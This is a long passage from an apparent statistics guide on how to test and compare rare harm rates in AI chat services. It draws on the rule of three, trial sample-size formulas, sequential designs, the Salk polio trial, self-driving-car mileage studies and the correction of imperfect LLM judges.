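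*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for informative priors because supposedly neutral ones disagree, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". A deliberately cautious bound can lead to worse decisions later. A company that treats 3/n as the likely rate might assign its reviewers to a harm that nobody has ever seen and neglect a more common one that it has measured. But a company that tests its own product also has a motive to choose an optimistic prior. The 100,000 earlier conversations in the last row count in full only if the old version behaved like the new one, which is often in doubt. Testers can publish the bound under a flat prior next to the bound they believe, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance came from the test.

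### Planning a test for one in a million

To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one in a million conversations, a tester needs about 3 million conversations without the harm, or 4.7 million if it occurs once. The hypothetical chat service handles that many in three to five days, but each one needs a label.

As in the earlier test of 30,000 conversations, a service whose harm rate is half the limit will usually fail. A sample of 3 million contains 1.5 events on average, and the probability that it contains none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. To pass 80% of the time, the service would need a rate of about 1 in 13 million. A larger test that allows some events will pass a good service more often. In each row of the next table, a service exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time.

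| Conversations | Most events allowed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 million | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 4.7 million | 1 | 31% | 92% |
| 7.8 million | 3 | 46% | 99% |
| 19.4 million | 12 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The tester has to choose a row before the test begins. If a tester plans for 3 million conversations, finds one event and then continues to 4.7 million in the hope of finding no more, the service gets two chances to pass. A service exactly at the limit would pass this improvised test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

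### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume independent conversations, but replies to the same prompt are not independent. Suppose a tester collects 3 million replies by sending each of 3,000 prompts 1,000 times, and that one possible prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful reply while the rest never do. The true rate is then 100 times the limit of one in a million, yet there is a 74% chance that the 3,000 prompts include no bad ones, however many times each is repeated. Usually the replies to one prompt are only partly alike. Survey statisticians then divide the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With 1,000 repeats and a correlation of just 0.01, the 3 million replies carry as much information as roughly 273,000 independent ones, and a test with no harms supports a limit of about 1 in 91,000.

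Test conversations may also differ from real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment. On the invented service, the 1% of conversations that are with people in distress account for 80% of harmful responses. If such conversations are ten times rarer in the test than in real use, the rate of harmful responses falls from 100 per million conversations in real use to about 28 per million in the test. A service exactly at a limit of 1 in 10,000 in real use would then get through 30,000 test conversations without a harmful response 43% of the time instead of 5%.

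The system can change during the test, often because the testers repair what they find. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault might be. If a tester finds an event after 2 million conversations, retrains the model and then sees a million clean ones, only the last million come from the system that users will get. Those conversations alone support an upper limit of 3 in a million on the event rate.

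Users also change their behavior after a test. Suppose someone then posts a way around the filter, and 50 people a day copy it. A service with a million conversations a day would gain 50 harmful responses per million. A test run before the post could not have revealed them, however many clean conversations it included.

### What drug regulators accept

Drug regulators work with much smaller samples. In 1994 authorities in the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on a guideline, ICH E1, which the US Food and Drug Administration published as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). It covers drugs that patients take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. About 1,500 people should take such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction,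 under the guideline that is reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no more than 3%, the limit given by the rule of three with n = 100.

If none of 1,500 people has a particular reaction, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 500. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a group of that size has only a 14% chance of including a case. The guideline states that trials before approval are not expected to characterise reactions that occur in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. It calls for larger samples when a drug has a small benefit, when the evidence of benefit rests on a surrogate outcome, or when healthy people will take the drug as prevention. Japan accepted as few as 500 people because it also required surveillance after approval.

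### Driverless miles

Self-driving cars raised the same problem with a much rarer harm. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

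| Event, and human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries, 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes, 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. These figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as exactly known and fixed, when it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

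Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that testers should count crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags protect people in driverless cars too. By that measure, 100 cars could cover the necessary million miles in a year. But this works only if the cars have no crashes during the test. Crashes are also only a surrogate for deaths, since a driverless car might crash less often but have deadlier crashes on average. Another reply, *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, objected mainly to how the press read the study, since Kalra and Paddock had never written that testing was impossible. It also noted that a car ten times better than a human driver would need far fewer test miles than one that is 10% better.

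By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which works out to three instead of about 58. The upper bound for three events is 7.75, which is still only 13% of the human rate if the human benchmark is right. Waymo could show this without billions of miles because the reduction is far larger than 20% and serious injuries are much more common than deaths.

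Even zero deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles would not quite be enough to show that its fleet was no worse than human drivers on deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance at the 2013 national rate. Those miles also span many software releases, which Waymo approves one at a time, so the newest release has driven far fewer miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached similar results with less data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*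 (2026) notes that unpublished mileage limits this whole line of research in the same way.

Kalra and Paddock's conclusion was about what companies could show before release. Most of the later evidence came from cars that were already carrying passengers, so it doesn't refute that conclusion.

### Can testing establish extreme reliability?

Aircraft software must meet an even stricter standard, often fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

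Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion through Bayesian reasoning. They start from a flat prior and ask how long a program will keep working after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the odds of another t₀ hours without a failure are even. The same formula applies to conversations. After 3 million clean conversations, the invented service has a 50% chance of at least one event in the next 3 million, which it handles in three days. The chance of a clean month, or 30 million conversations, is only 9%.

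A stronger prior would improve those odds, but the tester would have to justify it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester can run a program for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing. The tester essentially has to believe this before the test to conclude it afterward. Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. During tests of one command and control system, the total running time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

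These arguments apply less strongly to chatbots. Flight-control software may process ten inputs a second, so Butler and Finelli's target allows a failure probability of only about 3 in a million billion per input. A limit of one in a million conversations is far easier to test. Butler and Finelli also concede that testers can verify extreme reliability if a system receives inputs slowly in real use but runs quickly in a test. Testing a system that receives one input a month would take only about 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A company can also run many simulated conversations at once, though it still has to decide which replies are harmful.

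In their follow-up paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the component that decides whether each output is correct. For a chatbot, the oracle is the judge. If the judge misses half of all events, 3 million conversations with no detected event support an upper limit of 2 in a million, instead of 1 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They said the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

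Littlewood and Strigini reject two opposite responses to their argument. Some engineers want to abandon failure probabilities for software altogether, while others cite the argument to defend certification based on good practice, without any figure for reliability. Littlewood and Strigini object that neither side can show that its preferred practices prevent more accidents without estimating how often accidents happen. They have the better case, because a company that releases a chatbot accepts some rate of harm whether or not it states that rate.

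Designers can also try to reach a low rate by combining safeguards that are each easy to test, but the safeguards may fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. If two filters each miss 1 harmful reply in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss only 1 in a million, and a few thousand tests of each filter could be enough to support that figure. Suppose instead that 1% of harmful replies are hard to recognise, and that each filter misses a random tenth of those and catches everything else. Each still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, but both miss 1 in 10,000, a hundred times more than if their failures were independent across all harmful replies.

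## How many interactions a two-arm trial needs

By the rule of three, 30,000 conversations without a harm are enough to show that its rate is below 1 in 10,000. The invented chat service needs about 471,000 conversations in each arm to detect that a safeguard halves a rate of 1 in 10,000. Testers get this figure from a standard formula, which they can also use to find ways to make the trial smaller.

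### The sample-size formula

Let p₁ be the base rate and p₂ the rate with the safeguard. The number of conversations in each arm is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Each conversation counts as 1 if it contains an event and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The term in square brackets is the sum of the variances for the two arms. Dividing that sum by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between the two observed rates. Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction 5% of the time, so a two-sided test at 5% has z_α = 1.96. For 80% of trials to pass that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so z_β = 0.84. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

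For the invented service, (z_α + z_β)² is 7.85, the bracket is almost exactly 0.00015, and the difference between the rates is 0.00005. Each arm therefore needs 7.85 × 0.00015 / 0.00005², or 471,000, conversations. For 90% power, z_β rises to 1.28 and each arm needs 630,000. A one-sided test, which tests only for a benefit, would need 371,000 per arm at 80% power, but it could not show that a safeguard causes harm.

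| Base rate | Per arm, 20% reduction | Per arm, 50% reduction | Per arm, 80% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 35,000 | 4,700 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 353,000 | 47,100 | 14,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 471,000 | 147,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35 million | 4.7 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 353 million | 47 million | 14.7 million |
| Expected events, both arms together | 636 | 71 | 18 |

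If the service puts all of its million daily conversations into the trial, it needs about three months to detect that a safeguard halves a one-in-a-million rate, and almost two years to detect a 20% reduction.

### Events set the power

The last row of the table is the same for every base rate. When events are rare, 1 − p is nearly 1, and the expected number of events in both arms together simplifies to

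(z_α + z_β)² × ((2 − r) / r)²

where r is the relative reduction. The base rate has dropped out. Detecting a halving takes about 71 events, 47 without the safeguard and 24 with it, whether they come from 94,000 conversations or 94 million. Adding conversations that carry almost no risk therefore adds almost no power.

Fayers and Machin (1995), in *Sample size*, explain this with two extreme cancer trials. A trial that has enrolled all its patients contains no information about survival if nobody has died, and complete information if everyone has. In a British trial of stomach cancer surgery, the planners wanted 90% power to detect a rise in five-year survival from 20% to 34%. They first calculated that they needed 270 deaths, then that 400 patients would supply them.

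Testers who count events can also replace the normal approximation behind the formula with an exact test. If the arms are equal in size and the safeguard does nothing, each event is as likely to fall in one arm as in the other, like a coin toss. With D events in total and k of them in the arm that has fewer, the two-sided p-value is twice the probability of k or fewer heads in D tosses:

p = 2 × [C(D,0) + C(D,1) + … + C(D,k)] / 2ᴰ

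Here C(D,k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of D. This is called the conditional binomial test because it takes the total number of events as given. For arms of unequal size, *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) gives the general version, in which an event falls in an arm of n₁ conversations with probability n₁/(n₁ + n₂). According to *New, Shorter Small‐Sample Intervals for Vaccine Efficacy*, the makers of the Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine split their cases between the arms in the same way.

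A split of 5 events to 0 has a p-value of 2/32, or 6.3%, which is not significant. A split of 6 to 0 has a p-value of 2/64, or 3.1%, so the test needs at least 6 events to give a significant result.

| Events with the safeguard | Fewest events without it for significance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 23 |

Even a perfect safeguard cannot pass the test until the unprotected arm has six events. For an 80% chance of at least six, the expected number in that arm must be about eight, which requires about 79,000 conversations on the hypothetical service.

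The normal approximation is unreliable when there are few events. For a split of 4 to 0, the difference is 4 and its standard error is √4, or 2. The ratio of 2 exceeds 1.96, so the approximation gives a significant p-value of 4.6%, while the coin-toss calculation gives 12.5%. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* suggests that the approximation is reasonable for comparing averages when each group has 30 or more people, but that rule doesn't help here, because an arm with 30,000 conversations may contain only three events. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* compared five ways of calculating an interval for vaccine trials. Their widths were very similar once the total reached 60 cases, but with fewer cases the exact method gave the widest intervals.

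Because events come in whole numbers, the exact test's real false-positive rate is usually below 5%, and its power for the 471,000-conversation trial is about 77% instead of 80%. Some statisticians prefer the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It would treat a 5-to-0 split as significant, but it does not guarantee a false-positive rate of 5% or less. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) reviews this and other compromises. Testers should choose a method before they see the data.

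Equal arms need the fewest conversations in total, but an unequal split can leave fewer people unprotected. If the service holds out 1% of its users, the formula has to account for a protected arm 99 times larger. The holdout then needs about 315,000 conversations, a third fewer than the unprotected arm of an equal trial, and would produce about 32 harmful responses instead of 47. Collecting those conversations would take a month, compared with about a day for the equal trial.

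### The Salk polio trial

The 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine is the classic example of a trial that succeeded despite a low base rate. Meier's *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* explains the trial's size by counting cases. About 50 Americans in 100,000 caught polio in a typical year. With 40,000 children in each arm, a vaccine that halved the risk would leave about 20 cases in the control arm and 10 in the vaccine arm, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 in each arm, the counts would be about 50 and 25, which Meier considers persuasive. Similarly, the formula gives 94,000 children per arm for 80% power, and 40,000 per arm would have had less than 50%.

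The organisers seem to have set the trial's size on epidemiological and logistical grounds, without a formal power calculation (Thorlund and Gluud, 2026, *The Historical Development of Sample Size Estimation*). They had reason to want a wide margin, because polio rates varied greatly between places and years, and only about half of diagnosed cases were paralytic.

The trial combined two designs. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which ran it, planned to vaccinate second-graders whose parents agreed and compare them with all first- and third-graders, the "observed controls". Some health departments refused to take part unless the trial randomly assigned children to the vaccine or a salt-water placebo. About half the areas used each design. In the placebo areas, neither the families nor the diagnosing doctors knew which children had received the vaccine. *Evaluation of the 1954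 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial* gives the results.

| Group | Children | Paralytic cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas: vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas: placebo | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Placebo areas: no injection | 338,778 | 121 | 36 |
| Observed areas: vaccine, second grade | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
| Observed areas: controls, first and third grades | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |
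| Observed areas: second grade, no injection | 123,605 | 43 | 35 |

In the placebo areas, the evaluators estimated that the vaccine prevented 72% of paralytic polio, with a lower limit of 61%. If the vaccine had no effect, 148 cases would split as unevenly as 115 to 33 in less than one in a billion trials. In the observed areas, the estimate was 62%.

Much of the gap probably comes from who volunteered. Children who received the inert placebo had a far higher rate (57 per 100,000) than children in the same areas who had no injection (36). Families who volunteered were better off on average. Children in poorer, less hygienic homes tended to catch the virus as infants, while they still had some protection from their mothers, and grew up immune. The observed controls included children whose families would not have volunteered, which lowered the group's rate. If the share of non-volunteers was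 the same in all three grades, about 35%, the controls whose families would have volunteered had a rate of about 51 per 100,000, and the estimated reduction rises to about two-thirds. A company would make a similar mistake if it compared users who switched on an optional safeguard with everyone else.

The definition of a case also mattered. Doctors in the placebo areas reported 82 suspected cases among vaccinated children and 162 in the placebo group, a reduction of 49%. But these totals included 45 cases that were doubtful or not polio and 51 nonparalytic cases, and both kinds were about equally common in the two groups. Detecting a 49% reduction takes about three times as many events as detecting the 72% reduction seen in paralytic cases. Including cases that the vaccine did not affect therefore weakened the comparison, even though it raised the total.

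Laboratories found type 2 poliovirus in six children in the trial who had received the placebo and in none who had received the vaccine, which is the smallest split that is significant on the exact test. The estimated reduction was 100%, but the lower limit was only 33%. Polio killed four children in the placebo group and none in the vaccine group. Meier warns against making too much of such small numbers, and the exact p-value of 12.5% for the deaths supports the warning.

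The trial could not show that every later batch would be as safe as the ones it tested. Soon after the vaccine's release, a few batches caused polio, and health authorities halted distribution while they reviewed how the vaccine was made.

### Several conversations from one user

The coin-toss calculation assumes that events are independent. When people can get around a filter by opening a new conversation, the service should assign users rather than conversations to the arms. One persistent user may then account for several events, all in the same arm. As with repeated prompts, testers correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of the same user's conversations. With 20 conversations per user and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the trial needs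 about 918,000 conversations in each arm, from about 46,000 users.

A correlation of 0.05 is strong for rare events. If one of a user's conversations is harmful, each of the other 19 has about a 5% chance of being harmful too, which is 500 times the base rate. On average, each harmful conversation therefore comes with almost one more from the same user, so the trial needs about 138 events to provide as much information as 71 independent events. Testers who ignored the clustering would also conclude that a safeguard with no effect was helpful or harmful about 16% of the time instead of 5%.

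Heavy users increase the required sample further. If half the users have one conversation each and the other half have 39, the average is still 20, but almost every conversation belongs to a heavy user. The value of m should therefore be averaged over conversations rather than users, which gives 38. The design effect rises to 2.85, and each arm needs about 1.3 million conversations.

Counting only each user's first event prevents one person from supplying many events. But it also changes what the trial measures, so a safeguard that stopped a user's tenth harmful answer but not the first would appear to have no effect.

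### Stopping at a planned number of events

The formula requires an estimate of the base rate, which testers of rare harms often get wrong. Suppose the true rate on the invented service is 1 in 40,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. A trial that stops at 471,000 conversations per arm would have about 18 events across both arms instead of 71, and less than a 30% chance of detecting that the safeguard halves the rate.

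An event-driven trial avoids this by running until it reaches a planned number of events. For example, a trial of ventilator treatment for severe lung failure planned to continue until 520 patients had died, which would give it 90% power to detect a 25% reduction. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* points out that a low death rate would lengthen the trial without reducing its power, and a high one would let it finish with fewer patients. The drawback, as *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* notes, is that nobody knows in advance how long the trial will last. At a rate of 1 in 40,000, the invented service would take about four days to reach 71 events, instead of one day.

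Staff can watch the combined total without knowing how the events divide between the arms, so they can't time the end of the trial to favour either result. On a large service they should also set a minimum duration, because a trial that ended after one busy Saturday would cover only people who used the service that day. If users average 500 conversations a year, an average user would also take about two weeks to have 20.

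Zhang and Hattori (2026), in *Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events*, give the usual formula for the total number of events in two equal arms:

4 × (z_α + z_β)² / (ln R)²

where R is the rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it. For a halving this gives 66 events, close to the earlier 71. The formula assumes a small effect, though. For an 80% reduction it gives 13 events, and an exact test on 13 events would detect such a reduction less than 70% of the time.

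The formula also assumes that events are independent. For trials in which one person can have several events, Ingel and Jahn-Eimermacher earlier proposed multiplying the total by an inflation factor that grows with the differences between people. Planners rarely know these differences beforehand, so Zhang and Hattori propose stopping a trial when its estimate is precise enough, rather than at a fixed count. They calculate the precision from the pooled data without revealing who is in which arm. In their simulations, this kept the power close to its target without seriously raising the false-positive rate. This method would suit a chat service whose testers don't know whether ρ is 0.005 or 0.05.

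### Looking before the end

If testers compare the arms repeatedly to see how a trial is going, and stop at the first p-value below 5%, each comparison adds to the risk of a false positive. With five evenly spaced comparisons, a useless safeguard will appear to have an effect about 14% of the time. The rate rises to 19% with ten comparisons and 25% with twenty, and a false positive is eventually certain if the comparisons continue indefinitely.

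Group-sequential designs fix the number of looks at the data in advance and use a stricter threshold at each look than a single analysis would need. Janani, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Past, present, and future of Phase 3 vaccine trial design*, describe the two best-known versions. The Pocock method uses the same threshold at every look, a p-value of just over 2% if there are three. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it at each look, to about 0.05%, 1.5% and 4.5% for three looks. A p-value of 1.8% at the middle look would end a Pocock trial but not an O'Brien-Fleming trial. Janani and colleagues report that five large trials of COVID-19 vaccines used sequential methods and stopped early once the vaccines had proved effective.

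Suppose the invented service takes its first look after 24 events. An O'Brien-Fleming trial can stop there if the events split at least 21 to 3 between the arms, while a Pocock trial needs a split of at least 19 to 5. If the safeguard halves the event rate, the chance of stopping at that look is 2% with O'Brien-Fleming and 14% with Pocock. If it removes 80% of events, the chance is 42% with O'Brien-Fleming and 80% with Pocock. Pocock is quicker when a safeguard is very effective. But to detect a halving with 80% power, a Pocock trial must be ready to continue to about 83 events. An O'Brien-Fleming trial needs about 72, hardly more than a trial with no early looks.

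Anytime-valid methods let testers check the results after every event and stop at any point. One such test works as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets that each new event will fall in the unprotected arm. If the safeguard halves the rate of harm, two-thirds of the events are expected in that arm, so a bet designed for a halving multiplies the money by 4/3 when an event falls there and by 2/3 when it falls in the protected arm. If the safeguard does nothing, the two outcomes are equally likely and the bet is fair. A series of fair bets that starts with one unit has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 units. The tester can therefore declare a benefit at 40 units with a false-positive rate of at most 2.5%, the same as for the benefit side of a two-sided 5% test. The idea goes back to the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for checking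 the quality of wartime goods.

This freedom reduces power. The bet needs 13 events against 0 to reach 40 units, while a single exact test at the end needs 6 against 0. The bet detects a true halving only about 65% of the time within 71 events, and needs nearly 100 events to detect it 80% of the time. A tester who staked everything on each event would reach 64 units after 6 against 0, but would lose everything if one event occurred in the protected arm. Testers can instead spread the money across several bets, each suited to a different effect size.

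A group-sequential trial is usually the better choice for deciding whether to launch a safeguard, since a company can easily schedule three looks at the data. O'Brien-Fleming is the safer version if the effect may be modest. Anytime-valid methods are better for a dashboard that dozens of people check every day, because nobody can reliably count the looks. With either method, the testers also need to choose the outcome in advance, because switching from harmful replies to user complaints halfway through creates an extra chance of a false positive, which neither method corrects for.

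### Reading a null result

A trial that finds no significant difference may have shown that any effect is small, or it may have had too few events to show anything. Both are partly true of the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models help novices with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. A filter on such questions can prevent harm only to the extent that the models help.

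The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two arms. Both arms had internet access, and one also had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that used harmless materials. The main outcome was completion of three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

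| Arm | Completed all three | Rate | 95% interval | Rate assumed in planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5 of 76 | 6.6% | 2.8% to 14.5% | 18.8% |
| Internet and models | 4 of 77 | 5.2% | 2.0% to 12.6% | 40.4% |

The planners had expected about 45 completions and got nine. Because the counts were low, they replaced their planned test, which relied on the normal approximation, with Fisher's exact test before they knew which participants were in which arm.

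The risk ratio, the completion rate with the models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. But the interval for the absolute difference runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with the models to 6.9 points higher, which excludes the 21.6-point gain the planners had assumed. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks, but very weak evidence that they made no difference, since a gain of 6.9 points would have doubled the number who succeeded.

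Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Fayers and Machin advise against relying on power calculations made after a trial and recommend confidence intervals instead. They object mainly to circular calculations, in which researchers use the observed difference as the assumed effect. These give a power below 50% for any non-significant result, so they add nothing. Hong and colleagues avoided the circularity by choosing the effect independently of their result, but the confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is still more informative than the power calculation.

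A trial with few events at the end of a process may have many more at earlier steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, which just missed significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended almost every session, the difference was significant (80% and 63%, p = 0.025). However, participants decided whether to keep attending after they were randomly assigned, so these groups may no longer be comparable. The arm with the models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is another case of clustering, because the same people passed through one step after another, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent.

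Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants. They estimated that participants were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with the AI models, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact because so few tasks were completed. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit from the AI models of mid-2025, but they do not give a reliable estimate for the much stronger models released since.

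Null results like this have often misled doctors. Fayers and Machin describe a 1978 review of 110 "negative" medical trials, 71 of which contained statements such as "no significant reduction in mortality". Half of these had less than 60% power to detect a benefit as large as 50%.

### Why significant results from small trials exaggerate

A significant result from a trial with little power can also mislead. Suppose the invented service runs its trial with only 100,000 conversations in each arm. The expected split is then ten events to five, which is not significant. With 15 events in total, significance requires a split of at least 12 to 3, an estimated reduction of 75% when the true reduction is 50%. The trial can therefore reach significance only if chance makes the safeguard look much better than it is.

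Fewer than one in five such trials would be statistically significant, and those that were would estimate a reduction of about 80% on average, although the true figure is 50%. The exaggeration is greatest with very few events, where a split of 6 to 0 gives an estimated reduction of 100%. It shrinks as events accumulate because smaller differences become significant. An estimate of 50% first becomes significant at around 40 events.

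The average over all the trials, significant or not, would be much closer to the truth. The bias arises when companies announce only their significant results. Stopping a trial early because of an impressive result creates a similar bias, even when a sequential method keeps the false-positive rate at 5%.

Readers can see some of this uncertainty in the confidence interval. For a split of 12 to 3, the exact 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 7% to 95%, which includes the true 50%. But people who plan the next trial tend to use the single estimate, here an 80% reduction. They would then run 147,000 conversations in each arm, which would give them less than a 35% chance of detecting the true effect. A failure to detect it would look like evidence that the safeguard had stopped working.

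## Counting events with imperfect judges

The figure of 471,000 conversations per arm assumes that testers recognise every harmful response and never mistake a harmless one for a harmful one. To come close to that accuracy, people would have to read all 942,000 conversations in the two arms. Most testers therefore use a judge, which is a model or classifier that labels whether each conversation contains a harmful response. When harmful responses are rare, the judge's false alarms usually outnumber the real cases and can hide the effect of a safeguard that works.

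A judge's sensitivity is the share of real events it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged, so a specificity of 99.9% means a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real events, and it depends on both the judge and how common events are.

Suppose the invented chat service has a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. A million conversations without the safeguard contain 100 harmful responses. The judge flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only 8% of its flags are correct. The safeguard halves the number of harmful responses to 50. The judge then flags 45 of those and still flags about 1,000 harmless conversations, so total flags fall by only 4%, from 1,090 to 1,045. If testers count raw flags, the sample-size formula gives 8.3 million conversations per arm,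 and the trial takes about 17 days instead of one.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are real, without the safeguard | Apparent reduction | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 471,000 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 523,000 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 942,000 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 47% | 24% | 1.3 million |
| 90% | 99.9% | 8% | 4% | 8.3 million |
| 90% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 79 million |

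False alarms reduce power far more than missed events do. If a judge misses half of all events but never raises a false alarm, the trial only needs to be twice as large. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content*, report that the image-sharing site Pinterest adjusts its judges' instructions to minimise false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable.

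### Checking every flag

The simplest remedy is to have human reviewers read every conversation the judge flags and count only the events they confirm. If the reviewers make no mistakes, this removes the false alarms, and the trial needs 523,000 conversations per arm instead of 8.3 million. The judge would flag about 570 conversations in the unprotected arm and 546 in the protected arm, so the reviewers would read roughly 1,100 and confirm about 71.

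Reviewers can't confirm events that the judge missed. If the judge misses 10% of events in both arms, the relative reduction is still correct, but the absolute reduction is 10% too small. Reviewers should not know which arm a conversation came from or see the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it. Mixing in some unflagged conversations helps, because reviewers then can't assume that every conversation was flagged.

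### Subtracting the expected errors

Testers who cannot review every flag can try to correct the flagged share instead. If θ is the true event rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the share of conversations that the judge flags is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

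θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the invented service, the corrected rate is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges and shows how to calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge.

When events are rare, uncertainty about the judge's specificity makes the corrected event rate very uncertain. Suppose people label 10,000 harmless conversations to measure specificity, and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them, giving a corrected rate of 1 in 10,000. With 11 false flags, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero, and with 9 it would be about 2 in 10,000. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about three in either direction. To estimate the event rate to within 50% either way, people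 would have to label about 1.9 million harmless conversations. They could get an equally narrow interval by reading 154,000 random conversations and ignoring the judge.

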